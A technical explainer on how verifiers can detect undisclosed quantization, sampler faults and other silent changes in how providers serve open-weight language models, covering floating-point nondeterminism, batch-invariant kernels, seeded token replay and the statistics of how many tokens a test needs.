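# Detecting quantization and other silent changes in how a language model is served

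## What a provider can change, and why running the model again does not settle it

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs text through them. Some developers publish their models' weights, and any company with enough hardware can then serve these open-weight models to paying customers. Such a company is called a provider, and its public interface to one named model, which takes a prompt and returns text, is called an endpoint. The customer knows the model's name and price, but not what the provider runs behind the endpoint.

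Running a model exactly as its developer specified costs more than running a close approximation. Providers usually save money through quantization, which means storing the model's numbers, or computing with them, in fewer bits. This reduces memory use and slightly changes the results. Some providers disclose it. OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers, lets customers filter by precision, but according to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, "unknown" is an accepted label, and the service orders providers by price by default. Quantization is hard to detect from the output text. On the model card for Neural Magic's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B FP8* (2024), an 8-bit version of a small Meta model, the average score on a set of standard benchmarks is 65.90, against 66.47 for the original.

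The verifier is the party that wants to know whether the provider ran the model as specified. It may be a customer, an outside auditor, or a developer checking its own servers for faults. Most detection methods assume the verifier has a reference implementation, a trusted copy of the model and its sampling code running at the specified precision, so they work for open-weight models and for developers who hold their own weights. Sending the same prompt to the provider and to the reference implementation and comparing the two texts is not a reliable test, because the texts can differ even when the provider ran the model as specified.

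### From prompt to token

Before a question typed into a chat window reaches the model, the server wraps it in a chat template, a fixed frame that marks who is speaking and often adds standing instructions. The server then cuts the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 writes the current date into those instructions. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed that when their experiments ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different text on different GPUs, the processors that run these models, although the text would otherwise have matched. They had to hold the date constant before they could measure the hardware's effect.

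The model then processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, called prefill. For every token, each layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which later tokens use in attention. The server stores these vectors in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The model then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each decoding pass reads the cache and adds to it. Prefill and decoding perform the same mathematics, but Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a paper on verifying how a provider ran a model, put prefill's throughput at three to five times that of decoding. A verifier benefits from this because it can run a finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single prefill pass.

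Each pass ends with a list of logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler turns the list into a choice, and three settings govern it:

- Top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.
- Temperature controls how much chance enters. At 0 the sampler always takes the highest logit, which is greedy decoding, and higher values give weaker candidates a better chance.

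Many serving engines make the random draw with the Gumbel-Max trick. The sampler adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each surviving logit and picks the token with the largest total. A seed fixes those random numbers, so the same logits and seed always give the same token.

A wrong sampler setting can be as hard to see as a wrong weight. If the sampler is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked at temperature 1.0 and a 71% chance at 1.1. No reader could notice that difference in a reply, though the temperature change affects the probabilities for every token the service samples.

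All these steps rely on kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the GPU. The serving software picks kernels according to the hardware and the shape of the inputs. The template, weights, cache, sampler and kernels can all change while the endpoint's name stays the same. The cause may be a bug rather than an attempt to save money. Some services have run for weeks with a faulty sampler.

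### What quantization does to the numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the scale, and others hold the digits, called the fraction. BF16, the usual full-precision format for serving, uses 8 of its 16 bits for the exponent and one for the sign, which leaves only 7 for the fraction. Quantized formats use fewer bits per weight, and many store each weight as a small whole number, with one scale shared by a group of weights.

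| Format | Bits per number | How it stores a weight | Weights of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | floating point, 23 fraction bits | 32 GB |
| FP16 | 16 | floating point, 10 fraction bits | 16 GB |
| BF16 | 16 | floating point, 7 fraction bits | 16 GB |
| FP8 | 8 | floating point | 8 GB |
| INT8 | 8 | whole number times a shared scale | 8 GB |
| 4-bit | 4 | very small number times a shared scale | 4 GB |

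Four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.14 and 0.06, can be quantized to 4-bit whole numbers from −7 to 7. The scale is the largest weight divided by 7, which is 0.10. Dividing each weight by the scale and rounding gives 7, −3, 1 and 1, which convert back to 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.10. If the inputs to these weights are 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original weighted sum is 0.54 and the quantized one is 0.50. With 8-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127, the steps would be about eighteen times finer. A real model performs billions of such sums for each token. The errors largely cancel, so the output still reads well, but some error remains.

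Storing weights at 4 bits instead of in BF16 cuts the memory they need by almost three quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave gives its customers a rule of thumb that a billion weights take 2 GB in BF16 and 0.5 GB at 4 bits, so 8 billion weights shrink from 16 GB to 4 GB, plus roughly 5% for the shared scales. Quantization can also make a model faster. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* lists a 1.5-fold speedup on the company's H100 GPU from moving the weights and intermediate results to 8 bits.

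A provider can also save memory by quantizing the KV cache and leaving the weights unchanged. Novita AI's *How Much RAM Memory Does Llama 3.1 70B Use?* gives the FP16 cache of the 8-billion-parameter Llama as 0.125 GB for a thousand tokens and 15.62 GB for 128,000, nearly as much as the weights. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, can store the cache in FP8.

Quantization labels are imprecise. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured the files of several quantized models and found that builds labeled 4-bit or 2-bit held 11 to 40% more bits per weight than labeled, because the people who make them keep sensitive parts at higher precision. A "4-bit" build of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 averaged 5.2 bits per weight. The same file can also run with 16-bit or 4-bit multiplications, depending on the kernel. "The model at 4 bits" can therefore mean several different computations,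 and a verifier has to specify which one it expects.

### Whether an evaluation survives compression

A customer who pays for BF16 and gets a 4-bit model has been overcharged. Undisclosed quantization also matters to anyone who relies on published safety tests, because developers usually test a model at full precision, while the public often uses a compressed build. Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, argues that an evaluation holds only for the build that was tested, and that regulators should require evaluators to state the precision.

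His evidence comes from comparing builds of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at different levels of compression. Results on short tests barely changed. The model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests at every level from 16 bits down to about 1, and it chose the unbiased answer to ambiguous multiple-choice questions about 97% of the time. Ferrara also gave the compressed builds open-ended requests in eight languages and had another language model judge whether each answer contained a stereotype. With Claude Sonnet 5 as judge, the rate of stereotyped answers was 23.8% at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits.

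Those numbers do not show that compression makes a model biased. Ferrara never ran the open-ended test on the BF16 build, so there is no full-precision rate to compare with, and the uncompressed model may well produce stereotypes just as often. The trend also depends on the judge. A small judge model from the same Qwen family flagged far fewer stereotypes, but the share it flagged rose with compression, from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8%. Ferrara calls the rise provisional. On a different open-ended benchmark, both judges' ratings did show an increase between the 4-bit and 2-bit builds, so the question remains open. The study does establish that short-form test results can stay flat without revealing anything about open-ended answers.

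Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) provide better support for the worry. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, they tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks. Up to 21% of individual responses flipped between biased and unbiased after quantization while the overall score stayed the same, because flips in one direction offset flips in the other. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. The average effect looks milder. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports slightly more stereotyping in generated text, mainly under aggressive quantization, and less toxicity in some cases. On this evidence, evaluating the full-precision model gives a fair estimate of the quantized model's average results but poorly predicts its answer to any particular question.

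### Why an honest second run gives different text

Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. BF16 has so few fraction bits that the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which is just past the halfway point and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then rounds down to 1.0 again. In FP32 both orders give the same number.

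A model's layers consist largely of long sums, and the order in which the terms are added can affect the output. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in that order to thread scheduling, because a GPU works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts finish in an unpredictable sequence. The AI company Thinking Machines disputes this account in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It points out that a GPU that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times returns identical bits every time, and that the kernels in a normal pass through a language model share this property. A user's answer still depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because the server processes many customers' requests together and its kernels divide up each sum differently depending on how many requests there are. When traffic is light, for instance, a kernel may split one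 sum across several cores to keep them busy.

Hardware adds to the problem because the choice of kernels and the internal rounding differ between GPU generations. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, the other requests in the batch can also affect which parts a token passes through.

These differences are tiny and usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two candidates are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers diverged from that point.

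Thinking Machines measured how often this happens on a large model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature 0 and collected 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

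Yuan and colleagues tested a wider range of set-ups, twelve in all, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in BF16 under greedy decoding, its answers diverged on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The paper's best-known figure, a "9% variation in accuracy", is a standard deviation across the twelve set-ups on a competition test of only 30 problems, where one answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 1 point. Small differences have more room to grow in long chains of reasoning. The length of the reasoning model's answers on the competition test had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model.

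Even an honest provider's text would differ from the verifier's own in most long answers, so a mismatch alone does not show that the provider changed anything.

### What batch-invariant kernels fix

If answers vary because the order of addition changes, one remedy is to fix the order. Thinking Machines wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same sequence however many other requests share the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, but generation was slower. A test job on a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after some improvement. vLLM has since added the feature for many models and chips, though its *Batch Invariance* page still describes it as beta and says it may slow the server.

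Batch invariance does not guarantee identical results across GPU types or software versions. Yuan and colleagues stored weights in 16 bits but computed in FP32, which lets the order of addition vary but makes the errors too small to matter in most cases. Cooper and colleagues tested this method with seven matrix shapes on three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and no shape gave identical bits on all three. Their own kernels gave identical bits on all three GPUs for all seven shapes. These kernels make the order of addition depend only on the shape of the problem, and they avoid the GPU's specialised matrix units, whose rounding NVIDIA does not document. They cover the model's linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, but leave attention and the sampler to the ordinary software. Emulating one GPU bit for bit on other hardware is also possible, but slow.

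All of these remedies need the provider's cooperation, and the verifier must run the same kernels. A provider that doesn't want to slow its servers can decline. Repeatable output alone doesn't show that the model is unquantized, since a 4-bit model with batch-invariant kernels also returns the same text every time. Karvonen and colleagues note that verification becomes a simple equality check when both sides share the same model, software and hardware. Otherwise, the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept.

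### Telling noise from a real deviation

Karvonen and colleagues frame this decision as a statistical test. The verifier starts from a specification of the weights, precision, sampler settings and, where it applies, the seed. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the provider followed the specification and that every discrepancy is honest noise, meaning numerical differences between correct runs caused by hardware, kernels or batching. The alternative, H₁, is that the provider departed from the specification.

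The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer through the reference implementation in one pass and recomputes the logits at every position. Each prediction is based on the provider's preceding tokens, so one flipped token early on doesn't invalidate the comparison of later tokens, as it could if the verifier generated its own answer and the two texts diverged. The verifier scores each token by how far it deviates from the reference implementation's predictions, averages the scores over a batch of tokens into a statistic S, and flags the provider if S exceeds a threshold τ.

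The threshold comes from runs that the verifier knows to be honest, and someone has to choose those runs. Including several types of GPU protects honest providers with unusual hardware, but it also widens the range of scores that count as normal, so a subtle fault can fall within it. With one mixture-of-experts model, Karvonen and colleagues found that a second, legitimate software library differed from their reference about as much as a quantized KV cache did. They excluded that library from the honest runs, though another verifier might reasonably have included it.

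Researchers usually grade such tests by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty sample scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. AUC can overstate how useful a test is for auditing. Suppose 2% of honest samples come from an odd machine and score worse than everything else, while every faulty sample scores worse than the other 98%. The AUC is 0.98, but a verifier who refuses to flag more than 1% of honest samples must set the threshold among the odd machine's scores, and so catches no faulty samples. A stricter measure, AUC at 1% false positives, counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest samples and is scaled so that guessing still gets 0.5. The same test scores about 0.5 on this measure. Karvonen and colleagues report their results this way because a false accusation can be harmful.

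### What the verifier gets to see

How well a test can work depends on what the provider shares. If the provider shares only text, the verifier can collect many answers and compare their statistics with those from a trusted copy of the model. If the verifier has no copy because the weights are secret, it can still compare today's answers with last month's. This may reveal that the endpoint changed, but not whether it was right to begin with.

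Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. These can reveal a change even when the text stays the same, because a quantized model that picks the same token as the original often gives it a slightly different probability.

Text is more informative when the verifier knows the sampling seed, because the verifier can then reproduce the sampler's random numbers and use the reference implementation to predict one particular token at each position instead of a spread of plausible ones. Karvonen and colleagues found in their experiments that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties, and most of the rest had only two or three possible values. Greedy decoding needs no seed, so a customer can run this kind of check on any open-weight endpoint that accepts a temperature of 0.

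The activations, the internal vectors that the model computes at each token, provide the most detailed evidence. They are too large to send whole, so the provider would have to change its serving software to compress them into short activation fingerprints and send those with the text. Fingerprints reflect differences in the computation at every position, even when the chosen token stays the same. But they do not test the sampler, because a provider could produce the text by any means, run the correct model over it once, and send fingerprints that match perfectly.

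## The statistics: how many tokens a test needs

A faulty model and a correct one choose the same token most of the time. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed text from a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B with a known seed, 92% of its tokens matched the reference implementation's choice, compared with 99% for honest runs. One token is therefore weak evidence of how the provider ran the model. A verifier needs many, and how many depends on the size of the fault's effect relative to the noise in honest runs.

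### When a small error changes the token

Under greedy decoding, an error changes the token only if it changes which logit is highest. This can happen only if the gap between the two highest logits is less than twice the largest error. Suppose those logits are 5.00 and 4.97, and the error in each is at most 0.02. The first could fall to 4.98 while the second rises to 4.99, which would change the token. If the second were 4.95 instead, it could rise only to 4.97, and the token would stay the same.

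This rule is cautious, because errors that push both logits in the same direction cancel out. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition: the token changes if, for some rival token,

error in the rival's logit − error in the leader's logit > original gap between them.

The same reasoning covers random sampling when both sides know the seed. The sampler adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026), a paper on training models with text from untrusted machines, applies the rule to these totals. Two parties can pick different tokens only if the two best totals are within twice the largest difference between the parties' logits.

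Gaps that narrow are uncommon. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) measured the gaps in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, running in BF16. The median was 3.12, and only 8.1% of positions had a gap of 0.25 or less. They also compared token-by-token decoding with a single pass over the finished text, which is how a verifier replays an answer. The preferred token changed at 43 of 5,253 positions (about 0.8%), although both computations were correct. Near-ties were about twice as common in answers to multiple-choice questions as in arithmetic solutions, so a verifier gets more evidence per token from some prompts than from others. Some monitoring methods exploit this by searching for prompts on which the first token is nearly tied.

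The number format affects how large the errors are. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Sindiramutty, 2026) found that, across six model families, changing the batch disturbed logits 8 times as much in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as much in FP16 as in FP32. These are the ratios expected from the number of fraction bits in each format. Quantization adds larger errors. Fanucci and El Hassani counted matches on a 9-billion-parameter model at positions where it gave its top token less than a 99% probability. Machines running the unaltered model matched about 98.6% of the time, machines with FP8 weights 96 to 97%, and machines with 4-bit weights about 85%.

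Activations change even where the output token stays the same. Du and colleagues ran the same small model in BF16 and FP16 and found that the errors in its activations were about as large on prompts where the two outputs agreed as on prompts where they diverged. A verifier that checks only tokens misses most of this evidence, so activation fingerprints, which compress the activations with random projections, need far fewer tokens.

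### From a score per token to a sample size

Karvonen and colleagues give a token a score of 0 if it matches the reference implementation's choice. Otherwise, the score is how much higher the reference rated its own token. The verifier averages these scores over n tokens.

Suppose honest tokens have a mean score of μ0 and a standard deviation of σ0, and faulty tokens have μ1 and σ1. If the tokens are independent, the average of n honest scores has mean μ0 and variance σ0²/n, and for large n it roughly follows a normal curve. The faulty average behaves the same way, with its own mean and variance. AUC is the chance that the faulty average exceeds the honest one, which is the chance that their difference is above zero. That difference has mean μ1 − μ0 and variance (σ0² + σ1²)/n, so

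AUC = Φ( (μ1 − μ0) / √((σ0² + σ1²)/n) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal curve that lies below z standard deviations. Solving for the number of tokens gives

n = z² (σ0² + σ1²) / (μ1 − μ0)²,

with z = 3.09 for an AUC of 0.999. The difference in means enters as a square, so a fault that shifts the average half as much needs four times as many tokens, if the spread stays the same. If a fault doesn't raise the mean score at all, no number of tokens will reveal it by this method.

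Karvonen and colleagues published the means and deviations for Llama 3.1 8B. Honest tokens had a mean of 0.00 and a deviation of 0.04, while tokens from the 4-bit model had 0.04 and 0.21. The formula gives

n = 3.09² × (0.04² + 0.21²) / 0.04² ≈ 270 tokens.

With an FP8 KV cache, the mean was 0.01 and the deviation 0.08, so the test needs about 760 tokens. The mean shifts only a quarter as much, which alone would multiply the requirement by sixteen, but the scores also vary less, so it rises by a factor of about three.

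The team also measured AUC directly at different sample sizes for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and these measurements can be used to check the formula. One honest set-up, with the model split across four GPUs, had a mean of 0.00 and a deviation of 0.06. The 4-bit version had a mean of 0.05 and a deviation of 0.26.

| Tokens averaged | AUC from the formula | AUC measured | AUC at 1% false positives, measured |
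|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The agreement is partly luck, because the measurements pooled several honest set-ups and capped extreme scores before averaging, whereas the formula here uses uncapped scores from one set-up. At 100 tokens the test would still miss many 4-bit batches by the stricter measure in the last column, although the ordinary AUC looks excellent.

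### Why the real number is usually higher

The inputs are rounded to two decimals, which makes the estimates for small faults much less precise. A published mean of 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the estimate for the FP8 KV cache ranges from about 340 to 3,060 tokens even if every other input is exact. Karvonen and colleagues typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens in their own experiments. The 4-bit estimate varies less, from roughly 220 to 360 tokens.

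The scores also have heavy tails. In the honest Llama run on the reference GPU, at least 99% of tokens scored 0.00 after rounding, but about one in 10,000 scored 1.93 or more. If averages of 270 tokens followed a normal curve, a threshold of about 0.0057 would flag 1% of honest batches. But about 2.7% of honest batches contain a token scoring 1.93 or more, which adds at least 0.0071 to the average, enough to cross the threshold by itself. Verifiers therefore cap extreme scores and set the threshold from real honest batches. Karvonen and colleagues found that a well-chosen cap could reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold.

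The calculation above leaves out some evidence that would help the verifier. The published means exclude tokens that the reference's top-k or top-p settings would have ruled out, and these made up 0.92% of the 4-bit model's tokens but only 0.04% of the honest ones.

The formula also assumes that tokens are independent. But tokens in one response share a topic and a style, and a response full of near-ties will score high throughout. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch at random from all the tokens of a configuration, so their 300 tokens came from many responses. A customer gets less evidence from one 300-token answer than from short excerpts of many responses that total 300 tokens. If the scores of any two tokens in an answer had a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the average would be about four times as large, and the 300 tokens would provide about as much evidence as 75 independent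 ones.

Sample sizes don't transfer well between models and scoring methods. Llama's published scores for FP8 weights and for an FP8 KV cache have the same mean and standard deviation after rounding. But when Fanucci and El Hassani judged one response at a time on their own model, they distinguished FP8 weights from honest runs with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.997, while the AUC for an FP8 KV cache was 0.55, barely better than guessing. A verifier therefore has to measure the means and standard deviations for the model it intends to test.

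### When only part of the traffic is faulty

A provider may use the cheaper model for only some of its traffic, for instance when its servers are busy. Suppose a random 10% of tokens come from the 4-bit Llama and the rest from the correct one. The mean score then falls from 0.04 to 0.004. If the noise stayed the same, detecting a signal one-tenth as large would take a hundred times as many tokens, or about 27,000.

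The noise doesn't stay the same, because most of it came from the 4-bit tokens, and nine-tenths of those are gone. The variance of the mixed tokens is

0.9 × 0.04² + 0.1 × 0.21² + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.04² ≈ 0.0060,

where the last term reflects the difference between the two means. Adding the honest variance of 0.0016 gives 0.0076, a sixth of the 0.0457 in the undiluted case. The requirement therefore rises by a factor of about 17, to about 4,500 tokens.

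Providers are more likely to switch models between requests than between tokens, which makes averaging much less efficient. If one response in ten comes from the 4-bit model, the average depends heavily on how many of those responses the sample contains. With responses of 300 tokens each, the same calculation gives about 100 responses, or 30,000 tokens. Longer responses would barely reduce the number of responses needed, since the verifier would still need about 86 even if each were long enough to remove all noise within it.

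Averaging all the scores is a poor way to detect such a fault. The verifier can instead score each response separately and look for a cluster of bad ones. For faults that affect scattered tokens, it can average only the most extreme scores. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on a simulated bug that made the sampler choose at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the plain average could not detect the bug, but the average of extreme scores perfectly separated buggy batches from honest ones at 10,000 tokens.

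### When one failed check is conclusive

The arithmetic changes if a single failure proves a fault, as it can when the verifier is able to recompute the provider's result bit for bit. The verifier no longer has to estimate an average and needs only to find one bad record. If a fraction p of records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, each check misses with probability 1 − p, and the chance of catching at least one is

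P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When the fault rate p is small, a test needs roughly 3/p checks for a 95% chance of detecting a fault. At a 1% fault rate, it needs 299. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) uses this formula to plan audits of AI computation. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its records, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of catching it. The total number of records makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the number of checks need not grow with the provider's traffic.

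The formula assumes that the provider cannot predict which records the verifier will check, and that every check of a false record detects it. If checks detect only half of the false records, the effective fault rate halves and the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299.

A mismatched token is not conclusive in this sense. Khan and R found that about 8 tokens per thousand change even when the provider is honest. At that rate, a verifier who treated any mismatch as proof would have about a 91% chance of accusing an honest provider within 299 tokens.

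### False alarms across many tests

A 1% false positive rate applies to each test, so a monitoring service that tests 50 honest endpoints once a day should expect a false alarm about every two days, or about 180 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. If one more endpoint is faulty and the test always catches it, about a third of all alarms will be false.

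The simplest correction is to divide the tolerated risk among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the service would have to run each of its 18,250 tests at a false positive rate of about 1 in 365,000. Catching 99% of 4-bit Llama batches at that rate would take about 280 tokens per test instead of 210 if averages followed a normal curve, but their tails are too heavy for the normal curve to set such an extreme threshold. Observing a 1-in-365,000 event even once would take about 365,000 honest batches on average, or roughly 100 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 400,000 tokens for each honest Llama configuration.

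Retesting is more practical. If an endpoint must fail a second test on fresh prompts before the service accuses it, the false positive rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of false accusations drops from about 180 a year to about two. Retesting helps only with false alarms caused by chance. An honest provider whose GPUs or software differ from any used in the verifier's honest runs may fail the second test for the same reason it failed the first.

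## Controlled experiments: replaying tokens with the same random seed

The scores in the sample-size calculations above come from a method that Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR (Token-Divergence-From-Reference). The verifier replays the finished text with the same sampling seed, and the provider sends only the text.

### How a seed fixes the token

A sampler has to pick each token with the probability that the model gave it. The simplest way is to lay the tokens' probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw one random number in that range, and pick the token it lands on. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used model library, samples in this way. vLLM and most other modern engines use Gumbel-Max instead, because it runs faster on GPUs. The sampler picks the token i with the highest total

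ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is that token's own random number.

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution. Each can be written as −ln q, where q is a random waiting time with an average of 1 (an exponential variable). Picking the token with the highest total is then the same as picking the one with the smallest qᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the token's probability at temperature T. Dividing by pᵢ lengthens the wait, so improbable tokens usually take longer. Each token has the shortest wait with probability exactly pᵢ, so a token with a probability of 0.6 is picked 60% of the time.

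vLLM's code skips the logarithm and runs the race directly. *Break Step* (2026), a paper on training models with their own output, describes the steps in version 0.10.2. Each request that specifies a seed gets its own random number generator. The sampler applies the temperature and any penalties for repetition, removes the tokens outside the top-p set, divides each remaining probability by its waiting time, and picks the largest result.

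The verifier has to reproduce this noise position by position. When *Break Step* replayed text from two small models with the wrong seed, only 20 to 24% of the tokens matched. With the right seed but the noise shifted by one position, 20 to 23% matched.

With the same seed, software and hardware, the sampler adds no variation. *CoRun* (2026), which proposes a way to make serving repeatable, ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first one at a time and then in a batch of 32. The tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly between the two setups, although the answers were at most eight tokens long. *EigenAI* (2026) reports exact matches across 10,000 seeded runs on two separate H100 machines, but an A100 and an H100 produced slightly different logits. If two runs use the same sampling code and seed, any difference in their tokens must come from the logits.

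### Scoring one position

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the temperature is 1. The provider and the verifier have the same random numbers but slightly different logits.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared random number | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| Provider's logit | 2.08 | 1.88 | 0.50 |
| Provider's total | **2.38** | 2.33 | 0.40 |
| Verifier's logit | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.50 |
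| Verifier's total | 2.30 | **2.35** | 0.40 |

The provider returns token 1, but the verifier would have picked token 2. The verifier never sees the provider's logits, so it scores the claimed token entirely on its own numbers. It subtracts that token's total from the highest total:

margin = 2.35 − 2.30 = 0.05.

If the provider had returned token 2, the margin would have been 0, and token 3 would have given 1.95. The two leading totals were almost tied, so a small numerical difference can easily produce a margin of 0.05. A margin of 1.95 is hard to produce this way, because the two parties would have to disagree by that much about the gap between two logits.

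Both parties gave token 1 the highest logit, so both would have chosen it under greedy decoding. The random numbers created the near-tie. At temperature 0 the random term disappears, and the margin is the gap between the reference's highest logit and its logit for the claimed token.

Sometimes the provider returns a token that the reference's top-k or top-p filter would have removed. Such a token has no total, so Karvonen and colleagues treat its margin as infinite. They cap all margins at a high percentile of the margins from honest runs before averaging.

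They also tried other scores. The simplest records only whether the two tokens match, and it performs worse because it treats margins of 0.05 and 1.95 alike. Another uses a normal curve for honest errors and calculates how improbable each margin would be. With a standard deviation of 0.08, one of the values they tried, a margin of 0.05 is 0.6 standard deviations and one of 1.95 is 24. This score puts more weight on rare, large deviations but improved the results only modestly, mostly for sampler bugs.

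### The experiment and its main results

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. They took 2,000 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations, and generated up to 512 tokens for each. The reference setup ran vLLM on an H200 GPU with BF16 weights and sampled with a temperature of 1.0, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 50.

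The other honest runs used the same model and settings but did the arithmetic differently. Some ran on A100 GPUs, an older type, and some split the model across four GPUs. One used Hugging Face's library, with vLLM's sampling procedure copied into it so that only the model computation differed. Each of the main faulty runs changed a single setting: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 or a wrong seed.

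Each run produced about 380,000 to 810,000 tokens. The team used half of them to choose caps and fit a simple classifier, and the other half to test it on random batches of 1 to 10,000 tokens. They counted only scores above the honest level as suspicious, because otherwise a provider whose hardware matched the verifier's could have failed for agreeing too closely.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest of the three. In the table, each cell gives the AUC followed by the AUC at 1% false positives.

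| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.978 / 0.792 | 0.832 / 0.537 | 0.528 / 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.999 / 0.977 | 0.922 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.718 | 0.624 / 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.930 | 0.702 / 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.769 / 0.498 |

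The paper's best-known claim is that the method detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version by Karvonen and colleagues repeats this figure. The figure is for the ordinary AUC, which was 0.9993 at 300 tokens. The score on the stricter measure was 0.977 at 300 tokens and reached 1.000 only at 1,000 tokens.

The stricter scores are easier to interpret as catch rates. On the usual scaling, a score of 0.977 means that thresholds flagging at most 1% of honest batches catch about 95% of the 4-bit batches on average. For the FP8 KV cache, the corresponding catch rate is about 18% at 300 tokens, 44% at 1,000 and 86% at 3,000. A verifier may therefore need up to 10,000 tokens to detect that fault reliably, which costs a few cents at a few dollars per million tokens.

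Karvonen and colleagues detected faults more easily in the two 8-billion-parameter models. They detected 4-bit weights or a wrong seed after 100 to 500 tokens, and every fault in the main set within a few thousand. But on Qwen3-30B-A3B, they never detected the temperature change at a 1% false positive rate. The stricter score for that change settled at 0.4975, the lowest possible value, meaning the test caught no faulty batches.

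### Which runs count as honest

The temperature result depends on which honest runs the verifier accepts. The share of tokens that matched the reference exactly shows why.

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as the verifier | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, four H200 GPUs | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Honest, A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Honest, Hugging Face library | 99% | 99% | 95% |
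| FP8 weights | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| FP8 KV cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
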